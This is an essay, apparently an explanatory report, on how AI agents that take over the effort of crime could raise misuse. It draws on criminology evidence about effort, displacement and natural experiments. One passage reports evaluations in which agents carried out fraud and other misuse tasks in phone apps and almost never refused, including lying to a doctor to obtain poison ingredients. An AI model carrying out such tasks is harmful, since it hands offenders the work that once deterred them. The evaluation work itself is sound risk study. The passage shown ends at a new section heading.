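# How removing human effort changes the risk of misuse from AI agents

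## Effort as a barrier to harm, and what AI agents change about it

Misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for instance to defraud someone or break into a network. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025), following earlier writers, classes such acts as crimes "with" AI, as opposed to crimes against AI systems or by them. Most of these harms are older than AI, and they are not more common partly because they take effort. Effort here means the time, skill, money, attention and cooperation that a person must supply to carry out a harmful act. An AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser or an email account, can now supply much of that effort, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. How much extra harm follows depends on how much harm the need for effort was preventing, a question criminologists have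 studied since the 1970s, mostly with cars, shops and houses.

Joyriding, the theft of a car for the pleasure of driving it, has seven stages according to *Step 35*, a guide for police analysts from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. The thief prepares by getting tools and choosing a companion; enters a car park; loiters without attracting notice; chooses a suitable car without an alarm; gets in and starts it; drives out past whoever guards the exit; and afterwards enjoys the car and abandons it. Each stage can be obstructed. Shops can restrict sales of the equipment, attendants and patrols can make loitering awkward, and an immobiliser can stop a thief who has already got into the car. Someone who wants to joyride but has no tools, no companion and no idea how to start a car without its key fails at the first stage. Crime statistics don't include such people, so it is hard to tell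 how large the barrier is.

### Situational crime prevention

Situational crime prevention deliberately creates such obstacles by changing the immediate setting so that an offence takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less reward. The approach grew out of research by the Home Office, the British interior ministry, on institutions for young offenders. As Clarke recounts in *Situational Crime Prevention* (1997), the researchers found that a boy's chance of absconding or reoffending while he lived in an institution seemed to depend more on how it was run than on his personality or background. This suggested that ordinary crime might also depend on the setting. Most criminologists at the time were trying to explain what made people criminals and gave the setting little attention.

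Clarke defines situational crime prevention narrowly. Its measures must target a highly specific form of crime, change the immediate environment in a systematic and lasting way, and make the crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable in the eyes of many different offenders. Specificity matters because one legal category can cover crimes committed in different ways. In one British city, burglars who wanted cash and jewellery walked to older houses near the centre, while those who wanted televisions drove to newer suburbs and needed somewhere discreet to park. Making it harder to park discreetly may therefore stop only some burglaries. Similarly, an AI agent that removes the labour from one kind of fraud does not necessarily make another kind easier.

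The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* arranges the whole repertoire under five aims.

| Aim | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Harden targets; control access to facilities; screen exits; deflect offenders; control tools and weapons |
| Increase the risks | Extend guardianship; assist natural surveillance; reduce anonymity; use place managers; strengthen formal surveillance |
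| Reduce the rewards | Conceal targets; remove targets; identify property; disrupt markets; deny benefits |
| Reduce provocations | Reduce frustration and stress; avoid disputes; reduce emotional arousal; neutralise peer pressure; discourage imitation |
| Remove excuses | Set rules; post instructions; alert conscience; assist compliance; control drugs and alcohol |

An earlier version of the list had sixteen techniques. The criminologist Richard Wortley objected that it assumed offenders were already motivated, when crowding, frustration or encouragement from friends can create the motive on the spot. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, disputed much of his theory but expanded the list to address some of his concerns.

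AI agents most directly affect the first row. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 39* gives examples such as steering locks, entry phones, tickets that passengers need in order to leave a station, closed streets, and handguns that only the owner can fire. It also points out that the categories overlap, because a lock that slows a thief down makes the thief easier to catch. Similarly, a tool that finishes a job faster saves effort and may also shorten the time in which somebody could notice. *Situational crime prevention*, a teaching module from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), applies the same five aims to computer crime, with firewalls as barriers and platform moderators in the role of the car park attendant.

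### Offenders who weigh effort, risk and reward

All this assumes that a person willing to break the law will give up if it takes some extra work. The rational choice perspective, which Clarke and Cornish developed in the 1980s, supports this. They assume that people offend to get ordinary things, such as money, status or excitement, and choose how to get them based on the effort, risk and reward they perceive. These choices can be hasty and ill-informed, and Clarke says explicitly that the careful calculator of economic theory does not fit the reckless character of much crime. Still, interviews with burglars showed that avoiding risk and effort played a large part in which house they picked. Felson and Clarke (1998), in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, add that offenders focus on what is immediate and neglect what is remote, including eventual punishment. If so, effort may deter people more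 than its size would suggest, because they face it at once and face a prison sentence much later, if ever.

Clarke distinguishes the decision to commit a particular crime from the slower decisions to start, continue or stop committing a type of crime. Making a crime easier can change any of these decisions.

Effort does not deter everyone equally. Cornish and Clarke distinguish predatory offenders, who already have a motive and look for opportunities, from mundane offenders, who must first overcome their scruples, and provoked offenders, who react to pressure or insult. Removing the tedious work from fraud should matter a great deal to predatory offenders, but little to people who abstain from fraud because it is wrong.

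### Crime scripts and the kinds of effort

The seven stages of joyriding come from Cornish's 1994 paper, *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*, which borrowed the idea of a script from cognitive science. The standard example of a script is a visit to a restaurant, where people know without thinking that they enter, order, eat, pay and leave. A crime script lists, in order, the steps an offender must complete, from preparation to escape and use of the proceeds. In Cornish's example, professional car theft runs from the theft itself through concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. Unlike a diner, who has waiters to help, an offender works in a setting that is hostile or at best indifferent, so much of what experienced offenders know is how to recover when something goes wrong. Beginners mostly lack that knowledge.

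Because the steps form a chain, an agent's effect on risk depends on which steps it makes easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred people attempt an offence with seven steps. At each of six steps, 95% of those who reach it get past it, but only 5% get past the remaining one. About four people finish. If an agent removed all difficulty from the six easy steps, five would finish. If it instead made the hard step as easy as the others, about seventy would. The hard step is the binding step, the one that currently limits how much harm can be done. Showing that AI helps with some part of a crime therefore means little until we know whether it helps with the binding step.

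Ekblom and Gill (2015), in *Rewriting the Script*, argued that the script concept's foundations were unclear and too narrow for the research built on them. Their criticism applies more strongly to scripts as a theory of how offenders think than to scripts as an analyst's checklist, and the chain argument relies only on the checklist.

Steps also differ in the kind of effort they require. Cornish's inventory of what a crime may require of an offender includes expertise, special knowledge, resources and co-offenders. Time belongs on the list too, because someone may know exactly how to write to ten thousand strangers and still never get round to it. So does sustained attention. Preparations can stretch over days or weeks, with interruptions, and a plan that needs an hour's care every day for two months will defeat many people who could manage sixty hours in one stretch. The Center for Problem-Oriented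 Policing's *Step 34* observes that some crimes need several offenders to offset the effort involved. Each partner may refuse, want a share or talk. These requirements can partly substitute for one another, since money hires skill and skill saves time. A barrier that relies on only one of them is therefore weak against anyone who has plenty of another.

### Advice and execution

A chatbot that gives advice and an agent that carries out tasks remove different parts of this burden. Cornish separates "knowing that" from "knowing how", drawing on a psychological theory in which people learn facts first and turn them into skilled action through practice. Advice supplies the facts, but the user still has to practise and spend time on the task. A fraudster with an excellent script, for example, must still talk to each victim for as long as the fraud takes.

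With agent execution, the agent carries out steps of the act itself and holds the conversation, so the user doesn't need to learn the procedure. Advice reduces only the skill needed, while execution also reduces the hours of work. An agent can also monitor a long plan for the user and replace an accomplice whose job software can do. Criminologists use the term "crime facilitator" for whatever helps an offender commit a crime, and *Step 34* classifies trucks and telephones as physical facilitators and gangs as social ones. An agent is a tool, like a truck, but it also does part of the work, as a gang member would.

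Whether a model can act depends on the tools connected to it. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which examines 177,000 tools built for agents, notes that an agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its user but cannot itself act, and that tools in some domains make crime easier. Agents can also write new tools for other agents, so the pace of human developers no longer limits how fast the range of possible actions grows.

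Tests confirm that agents will carry out harmful tasks on instruction. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested five agents on misuse tasks in live phone apps, intercepting the final action of each task. Four of the five completed at least 78% of the tasks, and they almost never refused. In a broader evaluation of nine agents on 144 tasks, online fraud was among the easiest categories because much of it consists of ordinary app use, such as sending messages. Most agents did badly on unfair competition tasks, and one of them, Seed-2.0-Pro, succeeded at only 8.3%. These results show that a person can delegate the work of misuse to an agent, but not how many people would want to, or whether having to do the steps on the phone themselves was what had been stopping them.

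Evidence from actual offenders is less dramatic. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of underground cybercrime communities published in March 2026, found wide interest in generative AI but patchy and largely ineffective adoption. AI models and coding assistants had done little to lower the skill barrier for novices and had mainly increased what skilled users could do. Some of these findings will date quickly because the agents of late 2026 are much more capable than the tools those communities had tried. The study's explanation may hold for longer: technical skill, though admired in these communities, had already become marginal to making money from cybercrime. If so, making skill easier to acquire would not change much.

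### Uplift

Uplift is the increase in expected harm that an AI system causes, compared with the same world without it. If someone uses the system to commit a fraud they would otherwise have committed by hand, and the victim loses the same amount, the uplift is zero.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a schematic formula for the effect on a single user:

*C*(assisted) = *f*( *C*(user), *C*(AI), *X* )

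What a person can do with an AI's help depends on what the person could do alone, what the AI can do, and what external access they have between them. This formula contains no measured values. AI help may not always improve the result, because its effect varies with the user's expertise, the task, the model's reliability and the restrictions on its use. The formula also covers only capability, which is not enough for harm to occur, since a person may gain a capability and never use it.

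How much harm a capability leads to depends on how it changes people's behaviour. Felson and Clarke give the example of a shop that makes stealing easy, which causes more crime by drawing more people into shoplifting and by making each shoplifter more efficient. The first effect increases entry, the number of people who begin a harmful attempt. Greater efficiency can increase repetition, the number of attempts each offender makes, because time saved on one theft is available for the next. It can also extend reach, the difficulty or value of the targets an offender can take on. For example, a swindler who could previously manage only small sums from individuals might attempt to defraud a company.

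Increases in entry, repetition and reach multiply. If the number of offenders, the attempts each makes and the average harm per attempt all rise by half, expected harm rises to about 3.4 times its previous level. That estimate is probably too high for most cases, because it assumes newcomers are as persistent and competent as existing offenders. It also ignores displacement, in which a blocked offender moves to another place, target or type of crime, and the similar shift of active offenders towards whatever has become easiest. When a burglar switches to online fraud, the burglaries that no longer happen must be subtracted from the total.

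Any estimate of uplift from agents relies on an inference that Felson and Clarke state outright. If removing an opportunity reduces crime, they write, nobody can deny that "providing more criminal opportunity causes crime to go up". The history of burglary supports them. In their account of why burglary rates rose in the United States and western Europe in the 1960s and 1970s, the best predictor of a year's rate was the weight of the smallest television set on sale. Lighter sets were easier to carry off. More homes also stood empty during the day in those decades, so lighter televisions can't explain the whole increase.

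If raising the effort a crime takes reduces crime, lowering it probably increases crime, but not necessarily by the same amount. A lock that adds ten minutes to a theft affects people who are already trying to steal. A tool that saves ten minutes has to act partly on people who have never tried. Many of them stay honest for reasons unrelated to the ten minutes, and the tool may save time on a step that was never what stopped them. That suggests a smaller effect. On the other hand, far more people have never tried to steal than have, so even a tiny proportion of them would add many offenders. A widely available agent can also lower the effort of the same offence everywhere at once, whereas a lock protects only one door.

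## What happens to offending when effort rises or falls

Researchers can rarely make a crime easier on purpose to see who takes it up. Most evidence on effort therefore comes from natural experiments, in which a law or product changes how hard a crime is to commit for some people or against some targets, but not others. The change usually adds an obstacle, but the few cases in which an obstacle disappeared more closely resemble the arrival of AI agents.

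### Adding an obstacle

In 1976 West Germany required riders of powerful motorcycles to wear helmets, and in 1978 extended the rule to less powerful ones. There was no penalty until August 1980, when police began issuing on-the-spot fines. The rule was meant to improve road safety, but it also made it harder to steal a motorcycle on impulse, because a rider without a helmet now stood out. Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989), in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*, used police records from 1972 to 1986 to calculate thefts per thousand registered motorcycles. The rule had no visible effect on theft while it carried no penalty. Once fines began, the rate fell gradually, and by 1986 it was below 40% of its 1980 level, with about 100,000 fewer thefts a year.

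Since the fines covered the whole country, there were no unaffected motorcycles to compare, so the study looked at other crimes. All other theft rose by 21% over the same years, so a general decline in stealing can't explain the fall in motorcycle theft. Car theft, an obvious alternative for a joyrider, rose by only about 6,000, much as it had been rising before. Bicycle thefts jumped in 1981 and 1982 but by 1986 were more than 50,000 below their 1980 level, although changes in insurance and better locks make that figure hard to interpret. Motorcycle thefts had already fallen elsewhere when helmet laws were introduced. In London, they fell by 24% in a year, from 5,280 to 3,997, and in the Netherlands the share of people reporting such a theft in a national survey fell from 10.0% to 6.4%.

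Mayhew and colleagues expected helmet laws to deter mainly people who wanted a joyride or a way home late at night. A thief who stole motorcycles to sell could bring a helmet. They inferred from the size of the fall in thefts that most had been casual, though they had no direct evidence of the thieves' motives.

An engine immobiliser stops a car from starting without its own key. It comes closer to raising effort alone, because it doesn't make a thief conspicuous. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, compared theft rates in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008 for 24 models sold both with and without the device, adjusting for model, age, calendar year and year of manufacture. Because the rule depended on a car's date of manufacture and not its appeal to thieves, it came close to assigning the device at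 random.

They reported that the engine immobiliser cut a car's risk of theft by 72%. Part of the gap between cars with and without the device arose because thieves turned to older cars, whose theft rate rose by an estimated 26%. Allowing for this left a net fall of 46%. However, the two economists read the coefficients of a logarithmic model directly as percentages. Properly converted, the figures are 51%, 30% and 37%. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the net fall at 40%, with one theft averted for every 34 cars fitted with the device at €50 each.

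The estimated effect of immobilisers was about twice as large for the two cheapest classes of car as for the rest, and for executive cars it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This fits what Dutch police investigators believed: people who want a joyride or a lift home take cheap cars from the street, while professionals steal to sell. Thieves took about ten years to find a practical way around immobilisers, and the method still required preparation and technical knowledge. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) found a reduction in the United States too, with theft of cars with immobilisers falling by 80% relative to a matched control group.

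Homes show a similar pattern. In 1999, the Netherlands began requiring burglary-resistant doors and windows in new homes. Van Ours and Vollaard report in *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime* that the annual burglary rate in those homes was 0.8% instead of 1.1%.

An obstacle can also fail to reduce total offending. England required steering locks on new cars from January 1971. The textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* reports that between 1969 and 1973, London thefts of new cars fell from 192 to 47, thefts of older cars rose from 725 to 871, and the total went from 917 to 918. Two years after the change, London thieves could still find plenty of cars without the lock. The Dutch study covered a much longer period, during which unprotected cars gradually left the road.

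Some obstacles only impose a delay, such as the waiting periods, typically two to seven days, that many American states have at some time required before a buyer can collect a handgun. In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) compared changes in deaths between 1970 and 2014 in states that adopted such laws with changes in other states. They estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%. Because states that choose a waiting period may differ from the rest, the researchers also examined the Brady Act, a federal law that in 1994 imposed a five-day wait on 19 states that had none. The estimate was again 17%, and homicides by other means did not change significantly.

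*State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* casts doubt on that figure. It estimates that from the fifth year after a waiting period begins, firearm homicides are 0.99 times their expected level, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 1.14. That interval excludes a 17% fall. Waiting periods may still save lives, but their effect on homicide is too uncertain to show how much a few days' delay deters.

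The classic example of a small obstacle stopping people with a strong motive comes from a 1988 study by Clarke and Mayhew. After Britain replaced its toxic domestic gas with a cheaper non-toxic one, total suicides in England and Wales fell substantially and stayed lower. As *Situational measures and mechanisms* recounts, some people may have turned to other means, but the totals suggest that many did not. Clarke and Mayhew inferred that crime, where motives are usually weaker, should also fall when it becomes harder to commit.

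The gas case shows that a strong wish at one moment need not mean a lasting willingness to overcome obstacles, but it doesn't show that people with lasting aims give up easily. Luca and colleagues point out that suicidal impulses and anger tend to pass, so an obstacle that outlasts the crisis can prevent a death for good. Someone who wants money will probably still want it next month, and has time to look for a way round an obstacle.

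### Removing an obstacle

For years Hyundai and Kia sold many cars in the United States without immobilisers. Immobilisers were standard on 17% of their 2011 models, compared with 92% of other brands' models. Even so, insurance claims for theft of the two makes were close to the national average until 2020. Then videos showing a simple way to steal the cars spread on social media, and far more people learned of the existing weakness.

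The Highway Loss Data Institute (2021), an American organisation that analyses insurance claims, estimates that theft claims for Hyundais and Kias in 2021 were more than 30 times their 2019 level in Wisconsin and more than 10 times in Colorado. By the second half of 2023, the national theft claim rate for the two makes was more than 11 times its level in early 2020 and more than 8 times that of other brands, according to *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024), from the affiliated Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. These claims include stolen parts and belongings as well as whole cars.

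City totals suggest that thieves did not simply switch from other makes to Hyundais and Kias. Crosstown's *Auto thefts in Los Angeles hit highest count in nearly two decades* (2024) counted 25,825 reports of stolen vehicles in 2023, 64% more than in 2019. Police put Hyundais and Kias at 20% of the city's car thefts in 2022, as USAFacts reported. If their share was similar in 2023, they made up about 5,000 thefts, at most half of the increase of roughly 10,000. Los Angeles evidently had other reasons for the increase too, so national comparisons with other brands are a better guide to the effect of the videos.

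The same videos had very different effects from place to place. By the end of 2022 the two makes accounted for half of all stolen vehicles in several cities, but in at least eight others thefts of them had hardly changed. An easy method that anyone can look up is evidently not enough to produce a crime wave. Besides teaching the method, the videos started a fashion for stealing cars to show off. Some of the elevenfold increase therefore reflects a stronger motive, and nobody has separated how much is due to that and how much to lower effort.

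In February 2023 Hyundai and Kia began offering a free software update that prevents an eligible car from starting without its key. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) compared updated and non-updated cars during 2023 and 2024, adjusting for model, place, month, the driver's age and other factors. Updated cars had 46% fewer theft claims and 52% fewer thefts of the whole vehicle. Vandalism claims were 50% higher, probably because thieves damaged the car before discovering that it wouldn't start.

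Owners chose whether to get the update, and those who went to a dealer for it may also have parked more carefully, which would exaggerate its benefit. On the other hand, the update protects a car only if the driver locks it with the key fob, which many people don't do. Thefts of cars without the update also fell, especially in late 2024. Thieves who could no longer rely on the method may have left unprotected cars alone too (a diffusion of benefits), or the fashion for these thefts may have passed.

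Two smaller cases involve removing obstacles that governments had created. In 2015 Wisconsin repealed its 48-hour waiting period for handguns. Powell (2026), in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, used states that had kept their waiting periods to estimate what would have happened without the repeal, and found that it raised handgun suicides by about 30%. The result is barely statistically significant, and the study didn't measure whether suicides by other means fell. Wisconsin's rate had also been rising before the repeal. The method is designed to handle such differences, but the direct comparison for Wisconsin contributes only a tenth of the estimate.

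In Los Angeles, police put up traffic barriers that turned streets into dead ends in a ten-block area with the city's worst record of drive-by shootings. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, the area had seven homicides in the year before the barriers went up and one in the two years after. When the barriers came down, homicides returned to their earlier level. Chance may have played a part, since the numbers are small, but the rise after the barriers came down makes a coincidence less likely.

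### The asymmetry between raising and lowering effort

Removing the Los Angeles barriers simply reversed the effect of adding them, but the rise in Hyundai and Kia thefts was much larger than the falls achieved by making cars harder to steal. Claims for Hyundais and Kias multiplied by 11, while Dutch immobilisers cut thefts by 40%, a factor of about 1.7, and thefts in West Germany fell by a factor of about 2.5. However, researchers studied the American thefts because they were so dramatic, and nobody has systematically counted the many occasions when a crime became slightly easier and little happened. Wisconsin's estimated 30% increase may be more typical. The evidence therefore doesn't show that lowering effort generally has a larger effect than raising it.

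It is clearer that claims rose faster than they fell. In Wisconsin, they multiplied thirtyfold in two years. Almost two years after the software update appeared, Hyundai had installed it in only 41% of the eligible cars in the institute's data. By December 2024, claims for eligible cars had fallen by about 70% from their peak, but were still at 10 or 11 a year per thousand insured cars, more than three times the average for all makes. Claims Journal's *Hyundai, Kia's Anti-Theft Measures Fuel Steep Dip in US Vehicle Thefts* (2025) reported that thefts of the two makes fell by 37.5% during 2024. It also reported Hyundai's later statement that 68% of vulnerable cars had the update. The two makes' share of all American vehicle thefts then fell only from 16% to 14% in 2025, according to the trade magazine F&I and Showroom.

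Thefts could take much longer to fall than they took to rise. *Hyundai & Kia Thefts Were Not Just for Kia Boys* (Walford, 2026) describes a forecast that thefts of the most vulnerable models in Los Angeles will stay above normal until at least 2042. Forecasts that far ahead are unreliable, especially for a crime that partly follows fashion, but recovery could still be slow because each car has to be repaired individually, while a video can be copied for free and its viewers can't be made to forget what they learned.

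How much of this asymmetry applies to an AI agent depends on who controls it. A company can change an agent that runs on its own servers for all users at once, which would be like repairing every car overnight, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. A company might also block a kind of misuse only after users have learned that it benefits them, and some of them may then continue by other means. The American thefts can't show how many would, because the cars were fixed at about the same time as the fashion for stealing them ended.

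### What the cases have in common

Where a small obstacle had a large effect, many of the people it affected had only a weak or passing wish to commit the act. The Dutch results show this best, because the same device had much less effect on thefts of the cars that professional thieves wanted. Risk depends more on how many people are almost willing to commit an act, and how much effort each would spend, than on how determined the average offender is. Estimating risk therefore requires data on how that willingness varies between people, which criminologists have rarely measured.

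The obstacle also blocked a step that nearly every thief had to take. A motorcycle thief had to ride away, and a car thief usually had to start the engine. An equally inconvenient rule about an optional part of the theft would have achieved little. In crime-script terms, these measures happened to add a binding step, and the videos removed one.

Finally, few substitutes were as easy to steal and served the same purpose. A car is harder for a novice to steal than a moped, and a bicycle is impractical for a long trip home. In London, steering locks failed to reduce total car thefts because an unprotected car was an almost perfect substitute for a protected one.

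This condition also matters when effort falls. If an agent made one kind of fraud easy when another, equally profitable kind was already easy, it would mostly move existing offenders to the new kind and bring in few new ones, because anyone willing to commit fraud for that reward and that little effort could already have done so. The agent would add more harm if it gave people the first easy way to get something they wanted.

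### Determined and expressive offenders

A long-standing objection is that many offenders don't weigh effort at all. The criminologist Keith Hayward argued in *Situational Crime Prevention and Its Discontents* (2007) that rational choice theory has trouble with expressive crimes, which people commit out of anger or for excitement or status rather than for gain. Danger may even be part of the attraction. If so, adding or removing effort might not change these offences.

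Defenders of the theory reply that it allows for hasty choices and for excitement as a goal. Even a teenager who steals a car for fun, for example, prefers one that starts. *Situational measures and mechanisms* explains that the theory requires only that people take some account of effort and risk in pursuing whatever they want, so a harder route deters those who were close to giving up.

The natural experiments largely support this reply. Joyriding is one of the most expressive forms of theft, and both helmet laws and immobilisers seem to have deterred joyriders more than professionals. Gang killings in Los Angeles, which have little to do with gain, fell when driving through the area became harder. The Hyundai and Kia thefts suggest that reducing effort also affects expressive crime, since people who stole cars largely to show off responded strongly when stealing them became easy.

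The objection is stronger for determined offenders than for expressive ones, who are often impulsive and therefore easy to put off. A determined offender, such as a professional thief or someone planning an attack for a cause, will spend the extra ten minutes. Immobilisers had a weak and uncertain effect on theft of executive cars, which is what we would expect if determined offenders committed much of it. An agent that removes a little tedium should make little difference to whether such people try.

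Removing effort could still make a large difference to what determined offenders achieve. A determined person could get past every obstacle in these cases: a helmet, a device that professionals could avoid, a few days' wait. None required years of training or a dozen reliable accomplices. Requirements of that size stop even determined people, because wanting to succeed doesn't supply the training or the people. An AI agent that removed such a barrier would let these offenders do more, but the cases here don't show how much more.

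### How far the inference to AI holds

Effort rarely changes alone, and if offenders were mainly responding to something else, removing effort would have less effect than these cases suggest.

| Case | Reported effect | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Helmet fines, West Germany | Theft rate down by more than 60% in six years | A thief without a helmet attracted attention |
| Immobilisers, Netherlands | Car theft down by about 40% | Other ways of taking a car carried more risk |
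| Handgun waiting periods, United States | Gun homicides down by 17%, or hardly at all | Buyers had time to calm down; the Brady Act also required background checks |
| Street barriers, Los Angeles | Seven homicides in one year, then one in two years | Attackers had to drive back past their targets |
| Theft videos, Hyundai and Kia | Theft claims up elevenfold | The thefts became fashionable |

The most serious of these complications is the risk of capture. West Germany's helmet rule did not reduce theft until police enforced it, which suggests that thieves responded largely to the danger of being stopped. Immobilisers give the clearest evidence about effort alone, and their estimated effect was smaller. An AI agent may also raise or lower the risk of capture. It can shorten a job, which leaves less time for someone to notice, but using a company's agent may leave a record of every instruction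 on that company's servers.

The published cases may also exaggerate how much effort matters, because researchers and journals prefer striking results. Mayhew and colleagues studied Germany after two broader studies, one of them by Mayhew, Clarke and others, had noted the falls in London and the Netherlands almost in passing. The two earlier falls are therefore weak evidence by themselves, but the German study is stronger because it tested a prediction. Several estimates shrank with more work. Van Ours and Vollaard's headline estimate fell from about 50% in the working paper to 40% in print, and the estimated effect of the Hyundai and Kia update on theft claims fell from 53% to 46% as more data came in. Disappointing results do get published, as with the London steering locks, but probably less often.

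Most of the evidence concerns theft, especially of vehicles. There is much less on cybercrime, where AI agents are likely to matter early. NSCR's *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention* (2021), a review by a Dutch crime research institute, looked for studies that measured offending before and after an intervention and had a proper comparison group. The only ones it found tested warning banners, short messages telling intruders that someone is watching or that their conduct is illegal. Some banners reduced the number of intrusions and others had no effect, though they did seem to shorten the time intruders spent in a system. Banners change perceived risk or remove excuses rather than add effort, so as of 2021 no rigorous study had tested whether making a cybercrime take more effort reduces it.

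The theft videos gave only advice, and the thief still had to go out and take the car. Advice was enough because the rest of the theft was quick and the reward immediate. An agent that carried out the work would matter more in a fraud that takes weeks of messages. None of these natural experiments involved a tool that carried out the offence for its user, so they can't show how many people would commit a crime that took almost none of their own time.

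## Displacement: where blocked offenders go

An offender who runs into an obstacle can give up or do something else. Criminologists usually distinguish six types of displacement.

| Type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | The place | Burglars move to the next estate when police start patrolling the first |
| Temporal | The time | A street dealer works after the patrols have gone home |
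| Target | The victim or object | Car thieves take older cars that have no steering lock |
| Tactical | The method | A woman selling sex arranges meetings in advance instead of waiting on the street |
| Offence | The type of crime | A burglar takes up shoplifting |
| Perpetrator | The offender | A new dealer takes over an arrested dealer's customers |

A measure can also have the opposite effect, called a diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls beyond the places or targets it was meant to protect. After a scheme to secure homes in Liverpool, burglary also fell in nearby homes that the scheme had not secured. Burglars may not know where the extra protection ends, or may decide that the whole area is no longer worth the effort.

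If every blocked offender committed another crime instead, making one crime harder would not reduce crime overall. By the same logic, an AI agent that made one crime easy would only draw offenders away from other crimes.

### How often crime moves

Guerette and Bowers (2009), one of the most comprehensive reviews, started with more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention, 102 of which contained some evidence on displacement or diffusion. Those 102 yielded 574 observations, because one evaluation might look for movement both to other streets and to other crimes. Two reviewers independently judged whether each observation was consistent with displacement or diffusion (Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, *About the Data Presented in Table 1*). Displacement appeared in 26% of observations and diffusion in 27% (Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, *The Evidence on Displacement*).

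The two rates are nearly equal overall, but they differ by type of displacement. Almost half of the observations concerned movement to other places, and among these diffusion was more common (37%) than displacement (23%). For changes of target, method, time and type of crime taken together, the center's breakdown implies that displacement was more common (28%) than diffusion (17%). This second set of figures is more relevant to online crime, where distance hardly matters and a blocked offender is more likely to change target or method.

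For 13 of the evaluations, Guerette and Bowers had enough data to estimate how much crime moved, which a count of observations doesn't show. They calculated a weighted displacement quotient, which divides the change in crime in the surrounding area by the change in the protected area, after allowing for the trend in a comparison area. Suppose thefts in a protected area fall from 100 to 60, thefts in the surrounding streets rise from 50 to 60, and crime elsewhere stays level. The ten extra thefts offset a quarter of the 40 prevented, so the quotient is −0.25. A quotient of −1 would mean that displacement cancelled the whole benefit, and a positive quotient would mean that the surrounding streets benefited too. In the 13 evaluations, spatial displacement was on average smaller than the direct effect, so the measures still reduced crime overall.

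Johnson and colleagues updated the work on situational measures in 2012 and obtained very similar results. Bowers and colleagues (2011) reviewed police operations concentrated on small areas and also found, from 16 evaluations with usable data, that diffusion was at least as likely as displacement.

All these reviews may miss some displacement. Evaluators typically check the neighbouring streets for a fairly short time, so they would probably not notice a burglar who had moved to another city. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also warns that offenders may switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

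### The Jersey City study

Most evaluations treat displacement as a side issue. Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2010), in *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study*, describe what they believe was the first study to make it the main outcome. Police in Jersey City, New Jersey, concentrated officers on two small areas, one with a lot of prostitution and the other with drug dealing and violence, and gave no extra attention to two rings of streets around each. The researchers had chosen areas whose surroundings offered opportunities for crime, but did not already have so much crime that any displaced there would be hard to detect. They also chose offences that people commit for money, because they expected offenders who needed the money to carry on elsewhere.

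Trained observers recorded street activity in more than 6,000 sessions of 20 minutes. In the first month, visible prostitution in the target area fell by almost 70% and visible drug activity by 55%. In the two rings around the prostitution site, activity fell by 63% and 55% after adjustment for citywide trends. Drug activity also fell around the other site, but it had been too rare there for the change to be statistically significant.

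Interviews helped explain why so few offenders moved. Only three of the women arrested for prostitution and six of the 51 people arrested at the drug site reported working elsewhere. Many lived nearby and relied on people they knew. Dealers also feared violence from whoever controlled the next area, and one said, "it ain't your turf". Offenders more often changed their methods. Some women began arranging meetings with clients to stay off the street, and a few worked at different hours. One woman tried selling drugs, but she used the supply herself and fell out with her supplier.

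The study had no comparison sites. Besides making offending harder, the police arrested many people, some of whom had probably also been working in the surrounding streets, so their absence may explain part of the fall there. The journal article, *Does crime just move around the corner?* (2006), limits its conclusion to markets in drugs and prostitution. Sellers in those markets are more tied to a place than most offenders are, because customers need to know where to go.

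### Terrorists and card fraudsters

Displacement was much larger among terrorists. In January 1973 American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Their model let the number of each type of attack depend on recent numbers of the others, and estimated what changed when a new policy began. After screening began, hijackings and attacks on diplomats fell, but kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations rose. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes the shift from hijackings to other logistically complex attacks as one for one.

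According to CrimeSolutions, a research database run by the US Department of Justice, a 2006 review that combined five studies found that tighter airport security went with about 6 fewer hijackings and 7 more attacks of other kinds in each period. The overall effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This doesn't prove that displacement was complete, because the estimates are uncertain and four of the five studies cover roughly the same years, so they don't independently confirm one another.

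Better protection for American embassies also displaced attacks. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reports fewer attacks on embassy grounds and more on diplomats outside them. Hijackers eventually found ways around the airport detectors, and hijackings rose again between 1978 and 1981.

Payment card fraud is one example of displacement. A chip makes a card hard to counterfeit for use in a shop, but it does little to prevent fraud online, where a thief may need only the card's details. As chips spread, fraud with counterfeit cards fell and fraud in online purchases grew. But online shopping was also growing quickly, so displacement can't account for all of the increase.

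Offenders blocked from one kind of payment fraud do not always turn to other crimes. In Sweden, new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports no evidence that offenders switched to a range of other likely crimes.

### Customers of attack services

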